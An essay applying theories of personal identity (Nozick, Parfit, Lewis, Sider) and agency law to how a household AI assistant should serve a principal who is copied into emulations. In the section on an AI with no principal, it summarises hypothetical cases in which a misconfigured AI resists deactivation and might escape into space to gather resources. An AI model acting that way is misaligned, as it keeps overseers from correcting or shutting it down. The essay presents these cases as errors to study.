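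Loyalty may cope with two copies better than romantic love does. A family doctor can be loyal to both twins without seeing either as a substitute for the other, and a solicitor can act for a married couple buying a house. But if the couple divorce, the solicitor generally can't act for both in the divorce. Mara's assistant would face the same kind of conflict very quickly, perhaps with the first two messages about the savings.

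Other philosophers explain love by what people have been through together. Niko Kolodny treats love as a way of valuing a relationship, and Christopher Grau emphasises how shared history helps make someone irreplaceable. On views like these, a stranger with the same charm and sense of humour is no substitute, because she doesn't share that history. A loyal assistant might see its principal in a similar way. It has spent years handling her tax and helped arrange her mother's funeral, so it owes her something that it doesn't owe to the next customer.

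Whether a copy inherits that history depends on who can count as the other party to the relationship. If only someone identical to Mara can, at most one copy shares in the history, and in the equal case perhaps neither does. But Parfit said that each of the people who result from a division can call the original "my past self", and that they can share a past self without being the same person as each other. Each emulation could then say that the assistant had worked for one of her past selves. Unlike savings, the history can be shared without leaving either emulation with less.

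That seems the better answer for emulations who remember the funeral and are still grateful for the help. But it covers only the years before the copying. If the assistant works for one of them for the next ten years, it will have a history with her that the other doesn't share.

The crossed case is harder for Parfit's rules, because the person with the memories is not the one with the shared history. A husband whose wife loses her memory in an accident doesn't usually think he is now married to whoever best remembers the wedding. He may stay with her because of what they did together, even though only he remembers it. The injured woman is below the threshold at 0.40, so if R were all that counted, the assistant could send her away. But she has the body the assistant took to hospital appointments for years, and it still has her allergy records.

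## Lewis's reply: two principals from the start

Nozick and Parfit both began with one woman before the scan and asked how the later women are related to her. David Lewis rejected that starting point in *Survival and Identity* (1976), arguing that when one person seems to divide, two people were there all along, sharing one body and the same thoughts until they separated. If he was right, Mara's assistant has had two principals since it started work, and neither emulation has to inherit that status.

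### Lives made of stages

Lewis thought that a person extends through time as well as space. Mara's foot is one part of her, and Mara from noon until five past noon today is another. He called a short-lived part a person-stage. In his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he described a stage as a physical object that walks, talks and has beliefs. It begins abruptly and soon ends, so it can't do anything that takes long, and a stage of Mara could sign a cheque but not write a novel.

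Some philosophers don't believe in stages. Lewis gave them an argument and asked which premise they would deny. Here is the argument, slightly shortened.

1. A person-stage could exist. It might appear out of thin air, talk for a moment and vanish.
2. Two stages could exist in succession, the second exactly matching the first where it left off, because anything can follow anything.
3. There could therefore be a whole world of stages that matched ours in its local qualities at every point of space and time, and in its causal relations too.
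4. Our world has no features beyond those that depend on its local qualities and causal relations. A world of stages that matched it in these ways would be exactly like it, so ours is a world of stages.
5. Persons exist as well, and last much longer than stages. A person and her present stage don't fill the same space twice over, so the stage must be part of the person, as a leg is part of a table.

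Someone who thinks that all of Mara is present at every moment can reject the fourth step by saying that two worlds might match in all those ways and still differ in whether anything in them lasts. Lewis did not expect the doubters to accept his premises.

On Lewis's theory, stages belong to the same person when they stand in Relation R, the psychological connectedness and continuity that Parfit thought mattered in survival. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, quotes Lewis's definition of a person as "a maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages". Every stage in the collection must stand in R to every other, and the collection must include every stage that meets this condition. Lewis compared this to a train, which consists of all the coupled carriages and not just three from the middle. Course notes on Lewis's paper, which share its title, *Survival and Identity*, give the example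 of an adult's twenty-first-century stages, which all stand in R to one another but are only part of a person who was born earlier.

The definition gives one person for each body in an ordinary life, but two in Mara's equal case. All of her stages before the scan stand in R to the stages of both emulations. But the two emulations' stages don't stand in R to each other, so no single person can include both, and there are two maximal collections, A and B.

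```
A   ====================|-------------------->  first emulation
B   ====================|-------------------->  second emulation
    birth              scan
```

The double lines represent the same stages, drawn twice so that both people are visible. Gilmore compares such people to roads that share a first stretch and then fork. The proof that A and B can't both be Mara assumed that "Mara" named one person before the scan, but on Lewis's theory the name applied to two.

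### One woman in the kitchen

A visitor to Mara's kitchen before the scan would count one woman. Lewis agreed that this is the natural answer and explained it by how people count. Two people are identical at a time if they share a stage at that time, and A and B share every stage before the scan. Moyer (2007), in *The Paradox of Fission*, quotes Lewis's example of someone who asks how many people entered a duplication centre yesterday. The answer is one if we count by identity yesterday and two if we count by identity today, but counting by identity today is a strange way to answer a question about yesterday.

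Lewis thought people already count roads this way. If two roads share the stretch that a traveller has to cross, she will want to be told that she has one road to cross.

Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, finds the idea of two people in one place preposterous. If each weighs 150 pounds, he asks, why don't they weigh 300 together? He admits that Lewis can answer this, because the two people overlap and only one 150-pound stage is on the scales. His objection to the counting is harder to answer. If someone phoned to say that there are two people in your room, then explained that there is only one if you count by identity at the present time, Sider would suspect double talk, because he thinks that counting people just means finding out how many distinct people there are.

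Sider also reads the road example differently. Jane crosses what look like three roads on her way to a barn, but miles away they join into a single winding road. She still needs to be told "three", so he concludes that people who give directions count stretches of road.

Moyer agrees with Lewis about counting and thinks it is literally true that one person is present before the split. His evidence is how people talk about a statue made today from a week-old lump of clay. They readily say there is one object on the mantelpiece, though the clay is older than the statue. But if they hear that the lump is white all over and the statue is unpainted, they decide there must be two objects. So present differences affect the count, but past or future ones don't seem to.

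The dispute makes little difference to a company that charges for each person who uses an assistant. It would send Mara one bill before the scan, whether it counted people by identity at that time or counted stages.

### Both women gave the order

Like a rule based on Nozick's theory, a rule based on Lewis's needs the extra premise that the assistant owes its loyalty to whoever set it up. Nozick's theory allows at most one of the emulations to be the woman who did that. On Lewis's theory, the stage that set up the assistant was part of both A and B, so the same premise gives the assistant two principals.

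1. Find the stage that set up the assistant.
2. List every person who has that stage as a part. Each of them is a full principal and has been one since that day.
3. Credit whatever happened before the split to everyone who shares the stage that did it, and whatever happened later only to the person who did it.

Parfit's threshold rule also makes both emulations principals in the equal case, but it needs a further argument that a past self's claims on the assistant pass to her successors. Lewis's rule doesn't need that argument, because each emulation can truthfully say "I gave that instruction", just as Mara could have the day before the scan.

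An old promise shows the difference most clearly. Last spring Mara borrowed £8,000 from her sister and promised to repay it by Christmas. On Lewis's theory, A and B both made that promise in a single act, so the sister is owed £8,000, not £16,000. Like a couple who signed for one loan, either could have to repay all of it if the other can't. If the assistant applied Parfit's proportional rule to debts as well as savings, it would charge each emulation £4,000. The sister would then lose half her money if one of them went bankrupt, even though the other also remembers promising to repay her.

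The assistant's own promises work similarly. If it promised Mara never to tell her sister about an illness, on Lewis's theory it made that promise to two people. Someone who promises a couple to keep a secret normally needs both of them to release him from the promise.

Secrets from before the duplication are simpler to handle. Both rules let the emulations read Mara's letters, but under Lewis's rule each emulation is asking for her own letters, so the assistant has no more reason to refuse her than it had to refuse Mara.

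Since both emulations truthfully say they gave the old orders, the assistant can't use those orders to choose between them. It can sometimes exclude a copy, though, by checking the scan's date. Suppose a clinic scans Mara in 2035 and somebody runs the file in 2045, while Mara is still alive. If she set up the assistant in 2030, the emulation shares the stage that did so and is a full principal. If she set it up in 2037, the assistant can exclude the emulation, which remembers being Mara but shares only her stages up to 2035, before the setup.

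That seems a sensible way to treat a late arrival, and it is better than measuring how much Mara has changed in ten years, as Nozick's rule might require. But in the first version, the emulation has a claim on savings that the other woman spent ten years building up. The rule makes both of them principals but doesn't set each one's share.

### The wrong survivor

Lewis's larger aim was to reconcile the common-sense view that identity is what matters in survival with Parfit's view that relation R is what matters. He argued that the two views are compatible because stages stand in R exactly when they belong to one person.

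Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that identity and what matters in survival still differ. Mara's present stage stands in R to a stage in B's old age. If R is what matters in survival, then B's old age gives A what matters, even though it isn't part of A's life. The two stages do belong to one person, as Lewis's theory requires, but that person is B, and Parfit asked whether this was "the wrong person".

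In his postscripts, Lewis made the objection more vivid by having one of the two, A, die soon after the split while the other, B, lives for many years. Both had an ordinary wish to survive before the split. B got what she wished for, and A seems not to have.

Lewis's answer was that A could not have wished for exactly that. One shared stage does the thinking for both women, so any thought it has belongs to both. If the stage had a selfish wish for A's survival, B would have the same wish, and in B it would have to be a selfish wish for B's survival. One thought can't be both. The nearest thing to an ordinary wish that A and B can have is a plural one, "let us survive", and Lewis distinguished two versions of it:

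- weak: let at least one of us survive;
- strong: let all of us survive.

If the wish is mainly the weak one, it comes true for A even though she dies. If it is the strong one, it fails for both A and B, because they have the same wish. Lewis thought that B, at least, clearly has what matters in survival, so he concluded that the wish must be mainly weak.

He supported this with the example of an insurance policy from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. On Lewis's theory, two people share the stage that decides to have the recording made, and one of them dies in the accident. The policy therefore satisfies only the weak wish. Anyone who would be fairly content with it, or whose only worry is the new body, mainly has the weak wish.

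Mara's crossed case is much like this. The injured woman has an R of only 0.40 to Mara, on the invented scores used for Parfit's rules. If stages need an R of at least 0.50 to belong to one person, the injured woman's life can't include Mara's earlier stages, and there are three people in the case.

| Person | Life begins | Life ends | Set up the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mara's birth | At the injury, just after the scan | Yes |
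| B | Mara's birth | Still running as the emulation | Yes |
| Injured woman | At the injury | Still alive in Mara's body | No |

A is the woman who got up from the scanner and existed until the accident. The woman now in the hospital bed is a new person who has never given the assistant an order. If the threshold were lowered to 0.40, she would have been a principal from the start, with the same standing as the emulation. The rule treats people who lose their memories no better than Parfit's does, and it is just as sensitive to an invented threshold.

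Sider doesn't accept Lewis's answer to Parfit. He imagines that Ted divides into Fred and Ed, and that someone later tortures Fred while Ed lies in the sun in Hawaii. If Fred's future mattered to Ed in the way one's own future does, Ed ought to dread something that will never happen to him. Ed can't have a separate wish before the division, but Sider argues that this doesn't help Lewis. A man in a coma has no wishes, but if he will wake in a year and face torture, that is already bad for him.

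This reply is stronger for an assistant than it may be for a theory of survival. The assistant has a duty to benefit its principals, and what benefits them depends on their interests as well as on what they can wish for. A's early death is bad for A, even if nobody could have had a wish about A alone while the stages were shared.

### "Afterwards, transfer everything to me"

On the evening before the scan, Mara sends the assistant the order "Afterwards, transfer everything to me." She has £70,000 in savings and thinks the clinic will start one emulation, but it starts two.

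Lewis discussed a wish with the same fault. Someone who doesn't know she is about to divide thinks "let me survive". This wish presupposes a single thinker. Lewis said that unless "me" just means the momentary stage, it works like a description that fits more than one thing, as "the author of *Principia Mathematica*" fits both Russell and Whitehead. It can't name A in A's thought and B in B's, because A and B share one thought, so the wish as it stands can't come true.

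Lewis thought the two did get what they wanted, so he concluded that they must also have had the weak plural wish without realising it. In his view everyone has this wish but rarely thinks of it, just as people want not to suffer tortures too fiendish for them to imagine.

If the same goes for orders, "me" in Mara's message refers to neither A nor B, so the assistant can't carry out the order as she gave it and has to interpret it as a plural order. A weak version would be "transfer everything to at least one of us", which the assistant could obey by paying the whole £70,000 to the first emulation. A strong version would be "transfer everything to all of us". The assistant can't pay the whole sum to each of them separately, but it could put the money in an account they own jointly.

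Lewis's reason for preferring the weak reading works badly with money. Suppose the assistant pays everything to A. A has what she ordered. B gave the same order, so by Lewis's reasoning B has what she ordered too, although her account is empty. Unlike the person who lost out in the survival case, B is alive and can object. The joint-account reading is the better guess, because two people who own money together and write "send it to us" usually mean both of them.

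If Mara knows there will be two emulations, she can write a clearer order. Lewis allowed that predictions about someone who will divide may need disambiguating, and Parfit pointed out that we can easily do this by giving a name in advance to whichever person will wake first, or in the left-hand bed. Mara's emulations start at the same moment, but she could leave everything to the one on a particular server. The assistant would then know where to send the money. The order would still be B's as much as A's, so B would be giving away her own savings.

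### One Mara with two futures

Moyer accepts Lewis's way of counting but not his account of names. In his example, an hour before Adam divides into Cain and Abel, he says "I will visit London tomorrow". Cain goes to London and Abel doesn't. On Lewis's theory, "I" doesn't pick out one person, so the sentence can't be simply true. It sounds simply true to Moyer because Adam does get to London, though he concedes that intuitions about such cases are unclear.

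He also thinks that Lewis's hidden wishes would multiply. If there is a plural wish behind "let me survive", there should be another behind the wish that Adam visit London, and a plural belief behind the belief that he will. Everyone would have a second set of attitudes that they had never noticed. An assistant's position would be even odder, because it would have to assume a plural order behind every order from any user who might one day be copied.

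Moyer's solution is to add a third person besides Cain and Abel. This is Adam, a branching person who includes the shared stages and both of the later lines. A name refers to one of the three depending on which stage the speaker has in mind, so "Adam", said of the man walking into the duplication centre, refers to the whole branching person. Adam will be in London tomorrow, and he will be in Tokyo at the same hour. But it will never be true that he is in both at once, because no single stage of him is in two places.

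Sider reaches much the same verdicts without a fork. He accepts that there are stages and long series of stages, but he thinks a person is normally a stage, so the woman typing the order is the whole of Mara. She was once a girl because an earlier stage in the same series was a girl. Sider holds that it is still Mara who was once a girl, though her childhood may sound as if it happened to somebody else. He draws on Lewis's own theory of possibility, on which the defeated American presidential candidate Hubert Humphrey might have won because someone very like him wins in another possible world. On that theory, it is still Humphrey who might have won.

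Before the scan, Mara can say "I will be A, and I will be B". She can't say "I will be both A and B", because no later stage is both. Afterwards each emulation can say "I was Mara". Strictly speaking, neither is Mara, just as on this view a woman of sixty is not the girl she used to be. Sider accepts that a man remembering his childhood would be wrong to say "I am that irritating young boy" but right to say "I was".

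Sider's main evidence for the stage view comes from cases like a melted coin rather than from duplication. After the melting, the coin no longer exists but the lump of copper does, which suggests that they were two things. Yet it is hard to believe that there were two coin-shaped objects in one pocket. On the stage view there was one object, which continued as a lump but not as a coin. The view has more trouble with counting people over time. If a person is an instantaneous stage, the number of people the assistant has served since 2030 could be infinite. Sider concedes that in such questions "person" has to mean the whole series of stages.

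Both views solve the linguistic problem with Mara's order, because "me" now refers to somebody, but they don't determine where the assistant should send the money. If it pays everything to the first emulation, Mara could have truly said the night before both that she would have all of her savings and that she would be penniless, since one of her futures has the money and another has nothing.

As a rule of loyalty, Sider's view gives the same result as Lewis's once the emulations are running. Each emulation was the woman who set up the assistant, so each is a principal. Before the scan, though, Sider's view gives the assistant only one principal, whatever happens later.

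### A scan booked for next year

On Lewis's theory, the number of principals an assistant has today can depend on next year's events. Suppose Mara has booked a scan that will destroy her body and start two emulations. If the scan goes ahead, the assistant is working for two people this afternoon, but if the clinic closes first and nobody ever copies her, it is working for one. Her instructions, bank balance and thoughts are the same now in either case, so the assistant could not tell how many people it is working for by examining her.

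Parfit made a similar complaint. He thought Lewis's view was like claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. In *Part-Intrinsicality* (2011), J. Robert G. Williams observes that being a person at a given time seems to depend only on what that person is like, and not on her surroundings. He adds that the usual definitions of "intrinsic" can't capture this, because personhood seems to be a maximal property. Being a train is also maximal, since three carriages are a train only if no others are coupled to them, which is a fact about their surroundings.

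Lewis's rule is less troubling for loyalty than Nozick's, where a hidden rival took away an emulation's claim. With Lewis's rule, a later copy adds a principal without removing one. A may have to share her savings, but she remains a principal because she is the same series of stages, with the same record of orders, whether or not B ever separates from her.

Lewis thought that peculiar cases could have peculiar descriptions, since people don't divide outside science fiction and philosophy. Sider replies that the rarity of such cases doesn't matter. It seems just as obvious to him that there is one person in his room when he supposes that he will divide tomorrow.

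Until the scan, whether the assistant counts one principal or two makes no difference to authority or confidence. A and B say and think the same things until then, so they can't give conflicting orders, and neither can know something the other doesn't. The count could affect benefit in a household that shares an assistant. Suppose the assistant also serves Mara's sister, who will never be scanned, and divides a holiday budget of £3,000 equally among its principals. If the assistant counts by strict identity, Mara is two of the three principals and gets £2,000. If it counts by identity at the present time, she is one of two and gets £1,500. The smaller figure is obviously right, since otherwise anyone could increase her share by booking a scan. Sider's stage view also gives £1,500.

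A and B can have different interests even while giving identical instructions. Suppose that, to save money, Mara is about to sign a contract under which the clinic will run the first emulation for a week and the second for fifty years. On Lewis's theory, A is already the assistant's principal, and signing will cut her life short. Her interests matter even though she can't object on her own behalf, having no thought that B doesn't share. Sider's man in a coma can't object either, and what happens to him next year still matters. The assistant should at least warn Mara before she signs that one of the two will get only a week. An assistant that followed Parfit would also do this, out of concern for each of Mara's futures, but under Lewis's rule it also owes the warning to A because she is already its principal.

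## What to do when no copy is closest

When Mara's two emulations start at the same moment with the same memories, Nozick's rule picks neither of them. Someone still has to pay for the computers that run the emulations and insure the house while the two argue about who owns it. The rules based on Parfit and Lewis instead give the assistant two principals, but don't settle what it should do when those principals disagree.

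### Ties and missing evidence

Sometimes an assistant can't name a closest copy because there isn't one. In the equal case, each emulation has all of Mara's memory and character and none of her body. Even with the clinic's complete records, the assistant would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

A small difference can have the same result. Suppose a disk fault erases a tenth of the second emulation's memory, which lowers her score from 0.70 to 0.665. The first emulation is now closer, but Nozick's theory requires a decisive lead, and 0.035 is too small. Woike and colleagues call this kind of ranking a semiorder, in which differences count only above a certain size. Similarly, two shades of blue can look alike even though only one of them looks different from a third. Measuring the emulations again won't help if the assistant already knows how large the lead is.

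More evidence does help when one copy is clearly closest and the assistant doesn't know which copy that is. A post on the forum LessWrong, *moving away from physical continuity*, imagines a black box that clones cars down to the atom. Inside the box, it is obvious which car is the original, but someone outside can learn this only from the box's specification. Suppose Mara walks into a clinic that has such a box for people, and two women walk out. One has the body Mara arrived in and scores 1.00, while the other has a new body and scores 0.70. The women themselves may not know which is which, but the assistant could find out from the machine's log.

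If the assistant guessed, it would have an even chance of giving £70,000 in savings to the wrong woman. The right one would lose £35,000 on average, so it would be worth spending quite a lot of money to recover the log. The judges in the Martin Guerre case also lacked evidence, until the real Guerre appeared at the trial. But with two equal emulations, neither is the wrong woman, so money spent on a search would be wasted.

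Rough measurements can make it hard to tell whether there is a tie. If the assistant measures a lead of 0.06 and could be off by 0.05 either way, the true lead could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.11. That range includes the required margin of 0.10, so the assistant should measure again. Once it is sure the lead is 0.06, it should stop.

Even in an exact tie, the assistant needs to know which emulation is writing to it, because each will soon have letters and money of her own. Both remember Mara's passwords, so the assistant should give each a different new password on the first morning.

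### Whether loyalty ends with Mara

On Nozick's theory, if the two emulations are equally close to Mara, neither is her, though she should still care about each in proportion to its closeness. Woike and colleagues report that Nozick also thinks people should care about a closest continuer more than in proportion to its closeness.

People seem to favour their future selves in roughly this way. Woike and colleagues cite work by Molouki, who compared how people share resources with others and with their future selves. Liking, similarity, need and deservingness affected both kinds of sharing similarly, but people also strongly favoured their future selves. The comparison involved only one future self, so it doesn't show which one people would favour if there were two.

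Nozick's formula is awkward for the same reason. Mara should have equal concern for two equally close emulations, but neither is the closest, so the extra concern has no obvious recipient. If neither received it, Mara might have more reason to provide for a single emulation than for either of two. That would be hard to reconcile with Nozick's view that a tie is not like death.

The assistant could conclude that its work is over, since it served Mara and she no longer exists. But if she had reason to care about both emulations, it could keep looking after them for her sake, as it could under Parfit's argument. Loyalty on this basis would support paying for each emulation's computing and letting both read Mara's old letters, but it would not give either of them the right to give orders.

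Parfit (1993) agreed that Mara would be neither emulation, but thought her relation to each would contain what matters. On Lewis's theory, both emulations have been alive since Mara's birth and have been the assistant's principals from the start. So of the three theories, only Nozick's implies that the assistant might now be working for nobody.

### An AI with no principal

Harms has considered what might happen if a corrigible AI is mistaken about its principal. He gives four examples, with low confidence about how each would turn out:

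- The AI thinks every other agent is its principal. The humans tell it to shut down so that they can fix the mistake, and it obeys.
- The AI thinks its principal is the human who generated its training data, but nobody fits that description any more. Since it has no principal, it suspects an error and shuts down.
- The AI serves Alice alone, although its makers wanted it to serve the consensus of Alice, Bob and Carrol. Harms hopes that Alice would tell it to shut down for repair.
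- The AI serves an extrapolated future version of Alice. It resists when anyone tries to deactivate it, and it might try to escape into space to collect resources, though it still tries to limit its impact. After a long conversation with the real Alice, it accepts that there was probably an error and shuts down.

Harms expects that some of these mistakes would be catastrophic if the AI were not already fully corrigible.

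Mara's assistant could make similar mistakes. If it thinks only the original Mara can be its principal, a tie puts it in the same position as the AI whose principal no longer exists. If it mistakes the first emulation for Mara, it is like the AI that serves Alice alone. Alice might report the error, but an emulation who had just received a whole house would have less reason to. The assistant could also ignore both emulations and try to serve the woman Mara would have become without the scan, which would be like serving the future Alice. It could then overrule both emulations, who are real, based on its own guesses about a woman who doesn't exist.

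Harms proposes "graceful obsolescence" for an AI whose principal has died. In his illustration, an AI called Cora serves a man called Prince. If Prince dies unexpectedly, Cora tries to leave a note explaining that she has no principal, in case she is wrong about his death. She finishes any order she was already carrying out and then puts herself into a coma. She does the same if Prince has been missing for a long time without explanation. If he has named a successor, she serves that person instead.

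Stopping is a sensible default for the powerful AI Harms has in mind, which could do enormous damage by acting without supervision. But a household assistant may do more harm by stopping. If it stops before paying for the emulations' computers, both emulations may stop running. Finishing old orders is also risky, because the last order might have been to sell the house.

### Agents who outlive their principals

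Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because human agents often outlive the people they work for. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which sets out the main rules of American agency law, a principal's death ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it.

DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains why an agent needs a principal who still exists. An agent is an extension of the principal, who can send new instructions at any time. The agent has to interpret those instructions in light of what the principal wants now. If Nozick is right, a tie leaves nobody whose present wishes could guide the assistant. If Lewis is right, there are two people, who may now want different things.

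If a hidden emulation turned up after two years, a version of Nozick's rule that took effect only on notice would let the assistant's earlier payments stand.

The law also protects people who deal with an agent in good faith. When a principal dies, the agent's authority doesn't end with respect to a buyer until the buyer knows of the death. The sale of Mara's house to an innocent stranger might therefore stand even if the assistant knew it had no authority to sell. The assistant should tell the bank and anyone negotiating for the house as soon as it learns of a tie.

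Authority can also end while the principal is alive, if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree to what it is doing. Suppose Mara told the assistant to sell her house after the scan and buy a small flat near her sister, where she expected one emulation to live, controlling a robot. Even if both emulations are principals, as Parfit's and Lewis's rules imply, the assistant should check with them before it buys one flat for two people.

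DeMott contrasts agents with fiduciaries who act as substitutes, using their own judgment to serve someone's best interests. Trustees often work like this, and the same person can be both an agent and a trustee. After a tie, an assistant that follows Nozick would have a role like a trustee's. It could repair the roof and pay for the computers because Mara had reason to care about both emulations, though neither could give it orders.

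But a trustee who answers to nobody would be dangerous. DeMott describes *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, in which supporters of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage claimed to be the state's agents. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the supporters "answer to no one" and could decide for themselves what to argue. An assistant that appointed itself trustee of Mara's house would have similar freedom, so it should do only what can't wait, keep a record that both emulations can read, and give up the role as soon as it can.

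Two or more people can also appoint the same agent for the same matter, which makes them coprincipals. Lewis's theory comes close to this arrangement, but ordinary coprincipals know about each other. They can agree in advance that either may spend up to £500, or that selling the house requires two signatures. Mara couldn't make such an agreement with herself, and she may not have known she would need one.

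### Seven rules and three requests

Suppose the first emulation asks to cancel a magazine subscription, read the letters that the second emulation has written since the split, and sell Mara's only house. The second emulation hasn't mentioned the magazine, but she objects to the other two requests.

The table shows what the assistant would do under seven possible rules. The last column lists the theory that best supports each rule, assuming the assistant's loyalty is tied to that theory. None of the three philosophers proposed these rules.

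| Rule | Cancel the subscription | Show her the other's new letters | Sell the house | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and make safe | No | No | No | Nozick |
| Act only if both agree | Once the second agrees | No | No | Lewis |
| Let each command only what is hers since the split | Not covered | No | Not covered | Lewis, Parfit |
| Divide the assets | Depends who gets the subscription | Not covered | Yes, and each gets half | Parfit, Nozick on caring |
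| Give each her own copy of the assistant | Either assistant could | No | The two assistants disagree | Parfit |
| Draw lots | If she wins | If she wins | If she wins | None |
| Ask an outside judge | The judge decides | The judge decides | The judge decides | None |

The assistant can use different rules depending on what is at stake. A decision about a magazine doesn't need a judge, but one emulation shouldn't be able to sell a house just because the other was slow to answer a message.

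### The magazine

If the assistant freezes Mara's arrangements to keep them safe, the subscription keeps running. That does little harm at £12 a month, and a short freeze is worth it to give the assistant time to find out what has happened. A long freeze would be tiresome because the emulations couldn't change anything Mara had arranged.

Requiring agreement burdens two new emulations less than it would burden two strangers. If Mara was already bored with the magazine, both remember being bored with it. As they live apart and their tastes change, they will agree less often. Either could also use her veto to bargain, for example by refusing to cancel the magazine until the other gave her Mara's paintings.

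An example in Harms suggests a more flexible approach. Prince adds his friend Harry as a second principal. Harry then tells Cora to mass-produce a new drug, and Prince tells her not to. Cora checks that the two really disagree. Since she can't obey both, she considers herself free to obey either, and she refuses to make the drug because refusing has less impact.

An assistant could treat Mara's emulations similarly by asking which mistake would be easier to undo. A cancelled magazine subscription is easy to restart, so the assistant could tell the second emulation about the request and cancel if she didn't object within a week. It should not treat her silence as consent to sell a house, because a sale is harder to reverse.

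Joint consent should also have an exception for anything that either emulation needs to stay alive. If paying the first emulation's computing bill required the second's consent, the second could get rid of her by withholding it. The assistant should pay both emulations' computing bills even if one of them objects.

### The new letters

The request for the letters is easier to decide, because the second emulation wrote them after the split and they aren't part of the shared past. Neither Parfit's argument nor Lewis's theory gives the first emulation any claim to them. If Nozick is right, neither emulation is Mara, so the first can't demand the letters as Mara. The assistant should therefore refuse unless the second emulation agrees.

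Drawing lots for everything fails badly here because the second emulation would lose her privacy in a coin toss over who takes over from Mara, even though the letters were never Mara's. If the assistant draws lots at all, it should do so only for things that already existed when the scan took place.

Keeping the letters private is harder when the same assistant handles a deal between the emulations. Suppose the first offers to buy the second's half of the house. The second has told a friend that she would accept £120,000, and the assistant has read the message. According to the American Law Institute, an agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must deal fairly with each and disclose facts that would reasonably affect their judgment, unless they have said that they already know them or don't want to know. But an agent also must not use one principal's confidential information for anyone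 else's purposes. The assistant therefore can't tell the first emulation about the £120,000 without betraying the second, or keep quiet without withholding something the first would want to know.

Giving each emulation her own copy of the assistant would avoid this conflict. Both copies of the assistant would have Mara's old records, but each would read only one emulation's new letters. Neither emulation would have to start over with an assistant that knew nothing about her allergies or her mother's funeral. Parfit's argument supports this approach, since giving the second emulation an assistant takes nothing away from the first.

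The assistant would have to be copied early. If one assistant had worked for both emulations for a month, each copy would start with a month of the other emulation's private letters and would have to delete them. Each copy's loyalty would also need to be checked. When Prince tells Cora to copy herself, she does so reluctantly and tests every copy to make sure it remains corrigible to him. Mara's assistants would need a different test, because each has to be loyal to a different person.

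If the assistant were copied before the savings were secured, both copies would know how to move the £70,000, and whichever acted first could empty the account for its own emulation. The bank should freeze or divide the account before the second assistant starts.

### The house

Giving each emulation her own assistant would not settle what happens to the house, because the two assistants, however loyal and well-informed, would disagree. Letting each emulation give orders only about what became hers after the split wouldn't help either, because Mara bought the house years earlier.

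The assistant can keep the house safe for a while without deciding whose it is. But if insurance and repairs cost £400 a month, five years of waiting would cost £24,000, more than a third of the savings. A rule that requires both emulations to agree could prolong the delay indefinitely, and it favours whichever emulation is happy to wait. Emulations have no obvious need for a house to live in, so both may be willing to sell and disagree only about the money.

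Equal division is a fair way to settle that disagreement, because Mara's relation to each emulation is the same and Nozick's proportional concern also gives them equal weight. The assistant could sell the house, pay off the mortgage and give each emulation half of what was left. An emulation who loved the house would lose something that money might not replace, but neither would be homeless or poor while the other had everything.

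Dividing what Mara owned is easier than dividing what other people owed her. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer considers a killer who divides into two people, Lefty and Righty, each with half of the killer's brain. He calls them the killer's continuers if each would have been the killer had only that one survived. This definition is useful for a tie because people can accept it while disagreeing about what happens when both survive. Pummer then asks whether division increases the amount of punishment deserved.

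Lefty and Righty could each serve a full prison sentence, but Mara's emulations can't each own the whole house. A pension is more like the sentence, because each emulation could receive the full amount without taking anything from the other. But if Mara's pension is £900 a month, the pension fund would have to pay that twice. It took on only one pension, so £450 each seems fairer. Otherwise, anyone could get a larger pension by being copied.

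Drawing lots for the whole estate would give each emulation the same amount on average as dividing it, but would leave one with nothing. A draw makes more sense for something that can't easily be shared, with compensation for the loser. For example, the assistant could draw lots to decide which emulation names a price for half the house. The other then chooses whether to buy the first emulation's half or sell her own at that price.

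Let *v* be what the whole house is worth to the emulation who names the price, and *p* her price for half. If the other sells, she ends up with the house less what she paid, or *v* − *p*. If the other buys, she ends up with *p*. The two results are equal when:

*p* = *v* ÷ 2

If she values the house at £300,000, she can name a price of £150,000 for a half share and be equally content to buy or sell. The other emulation then picks whichever she prefers, so she too gets at least half by her own valuation. Business partners sometimes separate this way, although it can favour a richer partner, who can more easily afford to buy. That is less of a problem for Mara's emulations, because each begins with £35,000 and the same credit history.

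Winning the draw doesn't give an emulation a better claim to be Mara, which is acceptable when the emulations are exactly equal. A draw would be much worse for the two women who walked out of the cloning box, because it might take the house from the woman who bought it. In their case, the assistant should look for the machine's log first, and consider a compromise only if it can't find the log.

### Passing the dispute to a court

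A holder of disputed property can sometimes avoid deciding who should have it. Suppose a man dies, and his widow and his former wife both claim the money from his life insurance. If the insurer pays one, the other may sue. In a procedure called interpleader, the insurer can pay the money into court, name both women as parties and let the court decide.

Mara's assistant could try to do the same with the house and savings. It would not have to choose a theory of personal identity, and neither emulation could accuse it of favouring the other for being more charming. Harms also expects courts and other institutions to handle conflicts within his five-person principal, and he says corrigibility is not a general solution to such disagreements.

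The comparison with the insurer has limits, because an insurer that has paid the money into court can largely leave the dispute behind, while the assistant still has to know whose orders to follow the next morning. A court could divide the savings without settling which emulation may sign letters in Mara's name. The court would also need a reason for its decision. In the insurance case, the policy or the law may already favour one of the women, but in an exact tie there is no difference between the emulations' claims for a judge to find. The judge could still order a sale and an equal division, but that would be a choice about what is fair.

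Interpleader also works only if the claimants can go to court. An emulation might not count as a legal person, and Mara's body was destroyed in the scanner, so a judge might treat her as dead and give the house to the heirs named in her will. If her sister is the heir, she could also get the savings and would then be able to stop paying for the emulations' computers. If Lewis is right, the judge would have taken the house from two living people who already owned it.

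Unless the law recognised emulations, the assistant would do better to suggest a private arbitrator. The emulations could agree to accept the arbitrator's decision, and the assistant could carry it out. They might find it easy to choose an arbitrator, since on the first morning they trust the same people. They should avoid Mara's sister, who may inherit the house if neither emulation gets it.

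## Instructions given before the copying

The two emulations would not need an arbitrator if Mara had chosen between them in advance. Before the scan, she could write that the assistant should take instructions about her house and savings from the emulation on server one. People already do something similar when they name an executor, or a friend who will make medical decisions if they fall into a coma. The assistant would only have to look up a server number, and would not have to decide whether either emulation was Mara.

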